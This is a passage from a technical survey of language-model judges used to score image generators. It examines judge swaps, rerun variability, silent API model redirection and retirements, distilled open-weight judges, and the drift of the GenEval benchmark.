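Researchers can test whether a ranking depends on the judge by giving the same images and questions to a second model and comparing the scores. This does not require knowing the judge's particular weaknesses. Only the judge changes, so any difference beyond the random variation between reruns comes from that change.

A swap can reveal a shift in level, which means that the new judge is stricter or more lenient with every generator. It can also reveal a change of order, which happens when the new judge is harder on some generators than on others. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which tests how image generators handle figures of speech, has a small example of both. Two judges scored the same 200 pictures, which five generators had made from 40 prompts:

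| Generator | Main judge | Qwen3.8-Max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 78.50 | 76.35 | −2.15 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 77.17 | 75.72 | −1.45 |
| DALL-E 3 | 76.50 | 74.10 | −2.40 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 76.25 | 74.32 | −1.93 |
| DALL-E 2 | 73.83 | 71.15 | −2.68 |

Qwen3.8-Max was stricter by 2.1 points on average. DALL-E 3 had led GPT-Image-2 by only 0.25 points, and its score fell by 0.47 points more, so the two changed places. With 40 pictures per generator, a lead of a quarter of a point means very little, so this reversal is no reason to distrust either judge.

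### How far the level can shift

Some shifts are much larger. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) compares methods for adding conditions such as rain and snow to photographs. Claude accepted 75.9% of the results, GPT-4o 72.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.8%. The four best methods still ranked in the same order whichever judges the researchers used.

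Cohen's kappa was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o but only 0.37 between Claude and Gemini. Gemini's greater strictness explains nearly all of its disagreement with Claude about which pictures are realistic. Claude accepts 75.9% of the pictures and Gemini 43.8%, so they must disagree on at least 32.1%, which limits their kappa to about 0.40.

A kappa of 0.37 corresponds to disagreement on about 33.5% of the pictures, barely above that minimum. If the kappa and the acceptance rates come from the same pictures, Gemini accepted only about 3% of the pictures that Claude had rejected. The two judges seem to have agreed closely on which pictures were better but used different thresholds for accepting them. A low kappa between judges can therefore be harmless for a ranking, but it's a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what share of the pictures is acceptable.

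### Comparing scores across papers

A shift in level does no harm within one paper, where the same judge scores every generator, but it makes small differences between papers meaningless. Suppose judge B is five points stricter than judge A with every generator:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator X | 82 | 77 |
| Generator Y | 84 | 79 |

One paper uses judge A and reports a score of 82 for generator X, while another uses judge B and reports 79 for generator Y. A reader who compares the two scores will conclude that X is three points better, although both judges would score Y two points higher than X.

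Real scores can mislead in the same way. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, trained the part of an image generator that reads the prompt, so that the generator would do better with short prompts. They scored pictures from before and after the training with their own judge and with the official scorers of two older benchmarks:

| Benchmark and scorer | Before | After |
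|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench, official scorer | 85.0 | 85.9 |
| DPG-Bench, their judge | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| GenEval, official detector (pictures with everything right) | 68.3 | 77.6 |
| GenEval, their judge (pictures with everything right) | 75.8 | 83.5 |

On DPG-Bench, both scorers found a gain of about one point. But someone who compared the 86.6 from before the training with the 85.9 from after it would conclude that the training had made the generator worse. On GenEval, the same mistake would shrink a gain of eight or nine points to less than two. (The comparison isn't a pure judge swap, because Abdulrahman and colleagues had a language model rewrite DPG-Bench's questions as statements.)

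Scoring both generators' pictures again with one judge is much safer than correcting for the shift using a generator that both papers scored. In the example with figures of speech, Nano Banana Pro lost 1.45 points when the judge changed. Subtracting 1.45 from DALL-E 2's original score predicts 72.38, but Qwen3.8-Max gave it 71.15. With an error of 1.2 points, the correction can't settle a lead of two or three points with any confidence.

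### The swap in KnowVis

Yu and colleagues tested whether the *KnowVis* ranking of ten generators depended on its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.5 judge pictures from the same 240 prompts. Each new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.8222 with the original.

Ten generators make 45 pairs. With no ties, a tau of 0.8222 means that 41 pairs kept their order and four reversed, since (41 − 4)/45 = 0.8222. The published ranks confirm this. Nano Banana 2, Seedream 5.0 Lite and Recraft V4 stayed first, second and third with both new judges, and all the changes were further down:

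| Generator | Original judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Wan 2.7 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Kling Image 3.0 Omni | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Midjourney V7 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

No generator moved more than two places. The two new judges agreed with each other more than with the original, differing on only two pairs. Both put Qwen Image 2.0 above HunyuanImage 3.0 and moved Wan 2.7 Pro down to eighth. A rerun of the original judge also reversed four pairs, so the changes may have had little to do with using a different model.

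Yu and colleagues compare ranks, not scores, so the reversed pairs could also be near ties. With 240 pictures, a pass rate near 45% has a standard error of about three points, so another set of prompts might well reorder generators that are close together. The swap gives good evidence for the top three and for the broad division into better and worse generators, but little evidence that the sixth generator is better than the eighth.

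The share of pictures passed also changed with the judge. On the 480 pictures with human labels, the original judge passed 44.6%, GPT 5.5 46.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 47.3%, while people passed 38.1%. The difference between judges, at most 2.7 points, is small but about as large as the lead many papers report for a new generator.

Both Gemini judges could search the web with Google, but GPT 5.5 had no search tool. In a benchmark about world knowledge, this difference might matter as much as the choice of model.

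Swapping the judge in other benchmarks has mostly changed the score levels but not the rankings. In *MDMR-Bench*, the top three generators kept their places, while three closely matched ones below them changed order. A stable ranking is less impressive when the generators are far apart. *WorldCast* (2026) reports largely the same order with GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, but GPT-5.5 gave GPT-Image-2.5 an average of 72.8 and Qwen-Image 5.6, a gap so large that any reasonable judge would rank those two the same way.

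Judges can also agree on average scores while disagreeing on separate criteria. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), which tests generators that work from several reference pictures, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the generators identically by average score. But GPT-5 scored GPT-Image-1 lower than Gemini did on following the text (6.39 against 6.63) and higher on a criterion about the references (8.08 against 7.59). These differences largely cancelled out, leaving averages of 7.49 and 7.60. On another criterion, GPT-5 scored GPT-Image-1.5 slightly above GPT-Image-1, while Gemini scored it slightly below.

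### Agreement on single statements

Researchers can check a cheap judge against more capable models before relying on it in a benchmark. Abdulrahman and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model they ran on their own hardware. They collected 1,000 pictures they hadn't used while designing the judge's instructions. Each picture had a checklist of statements such as "there is exactly one backpack in the image". GPT-6 Sol labelled all the pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 350 and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 130.

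| Pair of judges | Pictures | Agreement on statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 350 general | 93.4% |
| Qwen judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 350 general | 90.9% |
| Qwen judge and GPT-6 Sol | 350 general | 89.8% |
| Qwen judge and GPT-6 Sol | 800 general | 90.2% |
| Qwen judge and GPT-6 Sol | 200 reasoning | 86.2% |
| Qwen judge and Claude Opus 5.5 | 130 general | 86.2% |

Three judges scored the same 350 pictures by marking statements as true or false. All three agreed on about 87% of the statements. On the rest, one judge disagreed with the other two. That judge was Qwen on about 6.4% of all statements, GPT-6 Sol on 3.9% and Gemini on 2.8%. If the majority is usually right, the Qwen judge is somewhat less reliable than the frontier models, but the frontier models also differ from each other on about one statement in 15.

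Agreement was lower on reasoning prompts, where the picture has to show something that the prompt only implies. It was also lower with Claude, which Abdulrahman and colleagues attribute to Claude's stricter grading. The Qwen judge would therefore have looked worse if Claude had been the reference. When a picture had to meet every statement to pass, the Qwen judge agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 84.8% of pictures. Its pass rate was two percentage points higher than GPT-6 Sol's, a difference that could be due to chance.

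The similar level partly reflects how the researchers set up the judge. They counted a statement as met only if the Qwen judge's probability of "true" was at least 0.998. A statement at 0.99 would count as failed, even though the judge's verdict would be "true". Raising this threshold makes a judge stricter without changing the model, so two papers can use the same judge and still report scores at different levels.

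### Checklists and overall scores

Judges seem to agree more when they answer narrow questions than when they give a general score. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Doubao-Seed-1.8, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini-3-Pro judge pictures from the same four generators in two ways. Each judge scored every picture on each aspect, such as consistency with the reference pictures, and also answered the yes-or-no questions on the picture's checklist. Agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was substantially higher with the checklist on most aspects.

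Part of the reason is that alpha penalises judges for scoring higher or lower than each other overall. Suppose one judge scores three pictures 8, 6 and 4, and another gives them 5, 3 and 1. The rankings and the gaps between scores are identical, but alpha is only about 0.24. A ten-point scale leaves a lot of room for such differences, because nothing defines how good a picture has to be to get a 6.

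An overall score also leaves the judge to decide how much each fault matters. For example, the picture of a blue motorcycle shows freshly painted doors, but the prompt asked for chipped paint. One judge might give it 8 out of 10 because the paint is a minor detail, while another might give it 5 because the prompt mentions so few details. With a checklist, both would answer "no" to the question about the paint and "yes" to the other five, so both would arrive at 0.83. The judges only need to agree on what is visible, because the checklist and the scoring formula determine what counts and how much.

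*Blending Concepts* (2026), a benchmark for visual metaphors, provides similar evidence for rankings. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 each judged 11 generators with multiple-choice questions and with scores from 1 to 5. Spearman's rho between the two judges' rankings was 0.991 for the questions and 0.936 for the scores. If there were no ties, 0.991 means that two neighbouring generators swapped places. For the scores, the squared rank differences add up to 14 instead of 2, so at least one of the 11 generators must have moved two or more places. But the questions and scores covered different qualities. Judges may find it easier to agree on what a metaphor means than on how harmonious the picture looks, whatever the format.

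Higher agreement between judges also doesn't guarantee better evaluation. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists did not always improve the evaluation of written answers. In image benchmarks, a checklist moves many decisions from the judge to the question writer. If the question writer makes them badly, every judge will apply the same bad decisions.

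### Errors that judges share

Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. If GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally accurate and their errors were independent, agreement on 93.4% of statements would mean each was wrong on only about 3.4%. But their agreement would be the same if they were both wrong on a further 10% of the statements. Telling these cases apart would require labels from people, and the reference labels in that study came from models.

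*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) found that three judges agreed more with one another than with people. The judges and several human annotators looked at 60 pairs of pictures and decided which picture expressed a value more strongly, or whether the two were about the same. The judges agreed with each other on 74% of the pairs (kappa 0.55). Against the human majority, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.30 and the other two only 0.12 to 0.14.

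All three judges tended not to call a pair equal. For 30 pairs, most people answered "about the same", while most judges did so for only five. When people did prefer one picture, the judges chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. Swapping one of these models for another would have made the results look fairly robust while missing the main problem, their shared tendency to pick a winner. People didn't agree very well among themselves either, with a kappa of 0.30, so some of the gap comes from the difficulty of the task. On the narrower question of whether a picture expressed a particular value, the benchmark's automatic method reached a kappa of 0.65 with human reviewers.

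The three *KnowVis* judges also share a bias, as they all passed more pictures than people did. Using a model from another developer doesn't necessarily help. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), judges from two model families were both too lenient towards pictures that a vision-language model had selected.

### Changing the question writer as well

Most judge swaps, including those in *KnowVis* and *MDMR-Bench*, keep the original questions, so they can't reveal gaps in the list.

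The questions may have a large effect on the scores. *What makes a good metric?* (2024) examined several scoring methods on prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Prompts for which a language model had written more questions tended to get lower scores, and the correlation was very strong for every method (Spearman's rho below −0.9). Prompt length could explain this, since longer prompts produce more questions and also give the generator more to get wrong, so the correlation doesn't prove that splitting a prompt into more questions lowers the score. Still, a large part of the score could be predicted from the number of questions, without looking at the picture.

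Some studies have replaced the question writer and the judge at the same time. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) used Gemini Flash for both jobs, in place of two older Google models, PaLM 2 as question writer and PaLI as judge. A filter that removes questions with no basis in the prompt rejected 13% of PaLM 2's questions and 2% of Gemini Flash's, so Gemini Flash evidently produced fewer unfounded questions. But because the judge also changed, a difference in the final scores could come from either change.

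In *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025), each model also wrote its own questions and then answered them. A comparison found that GPT-3 and LLaVA-1.6 wrote questions about very similar things when given the same prompts. This is somewhat reassuring, although two lists can cover the same objects and still differ in how many questions they include about each.

Cho and colleagues came closest to separating the two effects, because they gave the same lists of questions to several judges. When they started with their own questions and PaLI as the judge, switching to TIFA's questions lowered the correlation with human ratings about as much as switching the judge to mPLUG. But their lists came from different methods as well as different language models, and the correlations were for single pictures. To measure the effect on a ranking of generators, researchers would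 need to have two models write questions by the same method, give both lists to the same two judges, and compare the four rankings.

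## Repeat runs and judges behind closed APIs

The effect of switching judges is hard to interpret without also rerunning the original judge. In *KnowVis*, a rerun of the original judge reordered as many pairs of generators as a new judge did. Reruns are also hard to interpret, because scores can change between runs for several reasons that need different remedies.

### Why the same judge can give different scores

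Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is by dividing every logit before the softmax:

P(t) = exp(zₜ/T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/T)

With a logit of 6 for "Yes" and 4 for "No", the judge answers "Yes" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% at 0.5. At zero, the judge always picks the token with the highest logit.

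Random sampling affects single answers much more than average scores. Suppose a judge answers 1,000 questions twice. On 900 of them it has a 99% chance of saying "yes", and on the other 100 it has a 60% chance. About 66 answers would differ between the two runs, but the number of yeses would typically differ by only about eight, or 0.8 percentage points, because most of the changes cancel out.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. In a language model, the order can depend on the hardware and on how many other users' requests the server is processing at the time. If "Yes" and "No" have almost equal logits, a tiny rounding difference can reverse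 the answer. A judge that reasons before it answers is more likely to be affected, since one different word early on can change the rest of the reasoning.

The provider may also change the model behind a name, or withdraw it. Another research group may be unable to repeat a run because the first group didn't publish the judge's instructions, the image resolution, the amount of reasoning or the rule for reading the answers. The *KnowVis* judge could search the web, so it might find different pages in a later run even if the model stayed the same.

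### The KnowVis rerun

Yu and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a second time with the same settings. Its agreement with people fell to about the level of the two replacement judges:

| | Original run | Rerun | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on questions | 94.51% | 91.74% | 92.21% | 91.33% |
| Cohen's kappa on questions | 0.8236 | 0.7366 | 0.7475 | 0.7140 |
| Precision on faults | 92.07% | 83.63% | 86.74% | 86.03% |
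| Recall on faults | 80.22% | 74.44% | 73.41% | 69.11% |
| Agreement on whole pictures | 88.12% | 83.54% | 83.33% | 84.79% |

The share of pictures that passed hardly changed, from 44.6% in the original run to 45.0% in the rerun. According to the published precision and recall, the judge wrongly passed 56 pictures in the rerun, up from 44, and wrongly failed 23, up from 13. These additional errors nearly cancelled out in the pass rate, so comparing only the pass rates would make the judge look almost perfectly repeatable.

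The ranking of the ten generators changed as much as it did with another company's judge (Kendall's tau was 0.8222 in both cases). Qwen Image 2.0 rose from fifth to third, passing HunyuanImage 3.0 and Recraft V4. Wan 2.7 Pro fell from sixth to eighth, behind FLUX.2 Pro and Seedream 4.5. The top two and bottom two stayed in place.

Three of these four reversals also occurred with both Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.5. The fourth, Qwen Image 2.0's move past Recraft V4, occurred only in the rerun. The rerun's ranking differs from each replacement judge's on two pairs of generators and from the original run's on four. The original run is the outlier in both its ranking and its agreement with people.

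Yu and colleagues write that their comparison doesn't establish the cause. Random sampling seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in agreement, because it should correct about as many verdicts as it spoils. The original run was right on 423 of the 480 pictures and the rerun on 401. Even if the two runs shared no errors, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 7% of the time. If half of the original errors recurred, which is more realistic, the chance would be under 2%.

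The drop may be partly due to the researchers having refined the judge's instructions on half of the 480 pictures. If they tried several versions and kept the one that agreed best with people, its high agreement would have been partly luck and would tend to fall on a rerun. To explain the whole drop, agreement on those 240 pictures would need to have fallen by about nine points, but the paper doesn't report the two halves separately. Refining the instructions this way also can't have directly caused the changes in the ranking, which used the other 240 prompts.

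The web search tool and a difference in the model Google was running could each have contributed to both changes. Google's changelog for the Gemini API lists no update to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview between its release in February 2026 and mid-October, but Google could have made one without listing it. The temperature is also unknown, since the published settings include high reasoning effort and high image resolution but no temperature. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, so researchers using its newer models may not be able to set it to zero.

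The rerun weakens the claim that the *KnowVis* judge is nearly as good as a typical human annotator, which was based on the original run's 94.5% agreement. But one rerun can't show how much agreement usually varies. Three or four more would show whether it normally stays near 92% or ranges from 91% to 95%.

### Three runs of GPT-4o

A much steadier result comes from Qian, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *GIE-Bench*. Their benchmark tests models that edit photographs according to written instructions. After an instruction such as "change the color of the mug to red", GPT-4o answers a multiple-choice question about the edited picture, with two to five options. The researchers ran GPT-4o three times at a temperature of zero on the same pictures from four editing models:

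| Editing model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen | 61.02% | 61.48% | 60.74% | 0.74 |
| InsDiffusion | 35.46% | 35.37% | 35.19% | 0.27 |
| HQ-Edit | 7.78% | 8.06% | 7.69% | 0.37 |
| StableDiffusion | 5.19% | 5.46% | 5.28% | 0.27 |

Qian and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make the output deterministic, but the three columns still differ. The largest difference is small, at eight answers out of 1,080 per model. Changing the judge had a much larger effect. When Gemini 2 Flash answered the same questions, the scores of these four models rose by 1.8 to 5.2 points.

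The ranking of the four models couldn't have changed, because the closest two are more than two points apart. Qian and colleagues didn't include InsPix2Pix-CLIP and OneDiffusion in the repeat runs, and these two models are only 0.84 points, or nine answers, apart in the benchmark. A rerun could plausibly reverse a lead that small.

The results are also only average scores, and *KnowVis* shows that an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. But GPT-4o was probably more repeatable here than Gemini was in *KnowVis*, because it only had to pick an option, with no web search or long reasoning beforehand, and the question about the mug leaves little room for doubt.

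### Three runs with new pictures

In *MDMR-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues repeated both the image generation and the judging. Four generators produced new pictures for the same 101 cases three times, and Gemini-3-Pro judged each set. Every case required the generator to take several elements from one reference picture.

| | Nano Banana Pro | Nano Banana 2 | Seedream 4.0 | Seedream 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
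| Run 1 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 81.3 |
| Run 2 | 86.8 | 85.7 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Run 3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Mean | 86.2 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 82.7 |
| Standard deviation | 1.37 | 1.12 | 0.05 | 1.51 |

In the third run, Seedream 5.0 took second place with 84.3, ahead of Nano Banana 2 with 83.7, although the paper states that the two Nano Banana models led in all three runs. Seedream 5.0 had been last in the first run, 5.9 points behind Nano Banana Pro, but was only 0.4 points behind it in the third. The benchmark's main results use the scores from the first run.

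A standard deviation calculated from three runs is very imprecise. Seedream 4.0's 0.05 is probably a coincidence, since it's hard to see why one generator's pictures would be about 20 to 30 times steadier than the others'. Scores on this part of the benchmark probably usually vary by a point or so from run to run. If two generators each have a standard deviation of 1.3, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a two-point lead in a single run is weak evidence that one generator is better. Scores on the full benchmark, which has 2,390 cases, should vary less.

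This design can't tell how much of the variation came from the judge. If the two sources are independent, their variances add up:

σ²(total) = σ²(generation) + σ²(judging)

For example, if repeatedly judging one fixed set of pictures gave a standard deviation of 0.5 and the total standard deviation were 1.5, generation would account for √(2.25 − 0.25), or about 1.4. Nearly all of the variation would then come from the pictures, so a more repeatable judge would hardly reduce it. Zheng and colleagues would have needed to rejudge one set of pictures to measure how much of the variation came from the judge.

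### When a name leads to a different model

Researchers usually identify a judge by the name they send to the API, but the same name can refer to different models at different times. In March 2026, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and, according to Google's changelog, redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A program that requested the old model would keep running and receive answers from the new one.

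This may have affected *MDMR-Bench*, which names Gemini-3-Pro as its judge. GPT-Image-2, the top-ranked generator, came out in April 2026, about six weeks after the switch. The researchers probably added it later, since some of the paper's charts cover only "the original ten models" and omit it. If they used the Gemini API and had judged the other generators before the switch, the ranking combines scores from two judges under one name. GPT-Image-2's first place doesn't depend on this, because GPT-5.4 also ranked it first, by more than five points. The exact size of its 3.7-point lead under Gemini is less certain.

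Google made a similar switch on 8 October 2026, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anyone who repeats the *KnowVis* judge swap through the Gemini API today will get a different judge from the one named in the paper and will see no error message.

Some API model names are meant to point to different models over time. Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* announced that the name ending in "-latest" would switch to the new model on 6 March. A similar name for the Flash models switched in January and again in May. A paper that identifies its judge by such a name also needs to give the date of every run.

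A snapshot, a fixed and dated version of a model, avoids these switches for as long as the provider offers it. The table shows how long several models used as judges were available, counting OpenAI's snapshots from the dates in their names.

| Model | From | Until | Months | Requests after that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first snapshot | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 | fail |
| GPT-4o, third snapshot | November 2024 | January 2027 | 26 | fail |
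| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 | fail |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | October 2026 | 5 | go to a newer model |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 | go to a newer model |

A failed request does a benchmark much less harm than an unnoticed change of judge. Preview models are a particularly poor choice because providers may retire them quickly. OpenAI warns that it may give only two weeks' notice, and Google gave less than that for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

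A model can also be available to some researchers but not others. Since September 2026, Google has limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them. *VIF-Bench* used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judges. GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, and a research group that never used Gemini 2.5 can't start now.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the judge in many image benchmarks besides *GIE-Bench*, including WISE, R2I-Bench, TIIF-Bench and DreamBench++. OpenAI has withdrawn it in stages. It left the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026, and OpenAI (2026) said at the time that nothing would change in the API, which is what benchmarks use. The API versions have since followed, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of the same list:

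| Version | Date of notice | Shutdown | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | gpt-5.1-chat-latest |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |

In early December 2026, two of the three dated snapshots still work and will for about six more weeks. Scripts that request plain "gpt-4o" also still work. That name points to the August 2024 snapshot, according to a table a user posted in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

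OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave three months for the last two snapshots, with no reason given in its list. In the title of another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that the shutdown comes "without required notice". Three months may be enough for a company to switch its chatbot to another model, but switching is harder for a benchmark, because its new scores have to be comparable with old ones from the retired model.

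OpenAI's suggested replacements for GPT-4o wouldn't give benchmarks a shared or lasting judge. Two benchmarks that had pinned different GPT-4o snapshots would end up with different models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A benchmark that had followed OpenAI's suggestion to move from chatgpt-4o-latest to gpt-5.1-chat-latest would have had to move again in July 2026, when OpenAI shut that model down too. A newer model might also detect faults that GPT-4o missed, so its scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones.

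Until 14 January, the developers of these benchmarks can score the same pictures with both GPT-4o and a replacement. They should do this for every generator they want to keep in the ranking, since the shift in scores may differ between generators. If the two judges disagree on 10% of pass-or-fail verdicts, the estimate of the average shift would have a standard error of about one percentage point with 1,000 pictures. With 100 pictures, the standard error would be about three points, which is too imprecise to be of much use.

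After that date, the only option is to rescore all the old pictures with the new judge, which works only if someone saved them. Regenerating them may be impossible because image generators also disappear from APIs. OpenAI shut down DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in May 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 on 1 December, and it will shut down GPT-Image-2 in February 2027. Google announced that it would close Imagen 4 in August 2026.

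### Saving the judge's answers

Publishing every answer the judge gave, along with the pictures, lets other researchers verify old results after the judge is shut down. They can recalculate the scores, try a different scoring rule, or have people check a sample of the answers. But they can't use the published answers to score a new generator.

Saved answers would also help explain changes between runs. With the answers from both *KnowVis* runs, anyone could check whether the additional errors fell mainly on the 240 pictures used to refine the instructions, or on questions that the judge had looked up on the web. Yu and colleagues released their prompts, checklists and evaluation scripts, but their list of materials doesn't include the judge's answers. Zheng and colleagues plan to release scripts that record the model's identifier, the prompts, the order of the input pictures and the judge's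 output. If such a record had existed from the start, it might have settled which Gemini model judged GPT-Image-2.

The judge has already produced the answers, and the files are small compared with the pictures, so there is little reason not to publish them. Publishing two or three runs would be even better, because readers could see how many answers change between runs.

### Open-weight and distilled judges

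Anyone can store an open-weight judge's parameters and use it again years later without depending on a provider. Rounding differences can still occur, but researchers who control the software, the hardware and the number of pictures processed together can largely eliminate them.

How much accuracy is lost by using an open-weight judge depends on the task and the model. In *MDMR-Bench*, the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B did considerably worse than Gemini-3-Pro, disagreeing with people on about 310 more of the 5,924 questions. Yu and colleagues likewise report that smaller models did not show comparable reliability in their early trials. But on the simpler prompts of *GenEval 2*, a much smaller Qwen3-VL agreed with people better than GPT-4o did, so switching to it would have made a benchmark of that kind more accurate. On prompts that didn't require reasoning, Abdulrahman and colleagues' more recent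 Qwen judge came within 2.5 points of the agreement between two frontier models.

When a general open-weight model isn't good enough, developers can train one to imitate a closed judge, a process called distillation. UniGenBench++, a benchmark that relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro, offers such a model for offline use. The offline model has become more important since Google closed Gemini 2.5 to new users.

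Developers can easily underestimate what distillation costs if they measure only how well the student matches its teacher. Suppose a closed judge agrees with people on 85% of yes-or-no questions, and the distilled model agrees with the closed judge on 93%. If the student's departures from the teacher are unrelated to the teacher's mistakes, the student agrees with people on

0.85 × 0.93 + 0.15 × 0.07 = 0.80

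of the questions. It has lost five points, even though 93% looks excellent. The result could be anywhere from 78%, if every departure spoiled a correct answer, to 92%, if every departure fixed a mistake. Only a comparison with human labels can tell.

In Tu and colleagues' comparison, MiniCPM-V-2.6 performed no measurably worse than its teacher model, GPT-4o, though the test used pictures similar to those in the training data. Training on human labels, as for the *Qwen-Image-Bench* judge, avoids copying a teacher's mistakes but requires far more annotation.

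For a new benchmark, an open-weight judge is probably the best official scorer, provided that it comes close to the best closed models in a test against human labels. The developers can then run a closed model on a sample to look for errors the official judge misses. If only a closed model is accurate enough, they should pin a dated snapshot and publish several runs. However, storing a judge guarantees only that its answers stay the same. A judge that was accurate on images from 2024 may do much worse on images from 2026.

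## Fixed judges and newer image generators

A fixed judge can become less accurate as image generators improve. Its developers trained and tested it on images from older generators, and newer ones make more detailed images with subtler mistakes. Kamath and colleagues use the term "benchmark drift" for the growing gap between a fixed benchmark's scores and human judgement. In December 2025 they published a large audit of GenEval's drift.

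### The GenEval audit

GenEval uses an object detector to find the objects in each picture, CLIP to identify their colours, and geometric rules to check their positions. The audit shows what can happen to a fixed judge, but not how quickly a multimodal language model would drift, because GenEval's judge is not a language model.

Kamath and colleagues used all 553 GenEval prompts and eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. They also gave six of the generators longer, rewritten versions of the prompts, which made 14 sets of pictures in total. Three people annotated every picture, producing 23,226 annotations. They judged separately whether the picture matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so a picture with badly formed objects could still count as a match. All three agreed on 85.1% of the pictures.

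The table shows the results for the original prompts, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
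| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human ratings for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for the newest. The scores still placed 25 of the 28 pairs of generators in the same order as people did (a Kendall's tau of 0.79). Two of the three reversed pairs involve Gemini, which people ranked first but which came third by GenEval's scores, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel.

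With rewritten prompts, human raters scored Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini between 94.8 and 96.7, so the benchmark had become too easy to show clear differences between them. GenEval's scores for the same pictures ranged from 79.6 to 87.2, which wrongly suggested that the models still had plenty of room to improve.

The detector was trained on COCO photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. It recognized a dining table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but mistook one generated by Bagel for a bench. In another Bagel image, it labelled a toothbrush floating above a bus as a bird, probably because objects in the sky in COCO photographs are often birds.

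Researchers still use GenEval, partly because many older results depend on it. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports official GenEval scores and warns that detector errors can penalize correct pictures.

### Errors that stop cancelling out

The growing gap doesn't prove that the detector now makes mistakes more often. Suppose people find a share h of a generator's pictures correct, and the judge wrongly fails a share f of the correct pictures and wrongly passes a share g of the incorrect ones. The generator's score is then

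score = h(1 − f) + (1 − h)g

With f = 0.20 and g = 0.19, this formula gives 44.9 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 53.5 for Stable Diffusion XL and 75.8 for Gemini, all within half a point of GenEval's real scores. The error rates are the same for all three. Stable Diffusion 2.1 made so many incorrect pictures that those wrongly passed offset the correct ones wrongly failed. Gemini made few incorrect pictures, so almost all the errors lowered its score.

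When GenEval came out, it disagreed with people on 17% of pictures. A gap of 17.7 points requires errors on at least 17.7% of Gemini's pictures, which is only slightly higher than that original rate. Much of the drift may therefore come from errors that GenEval made from the start but that originally cancelled out in the averages.

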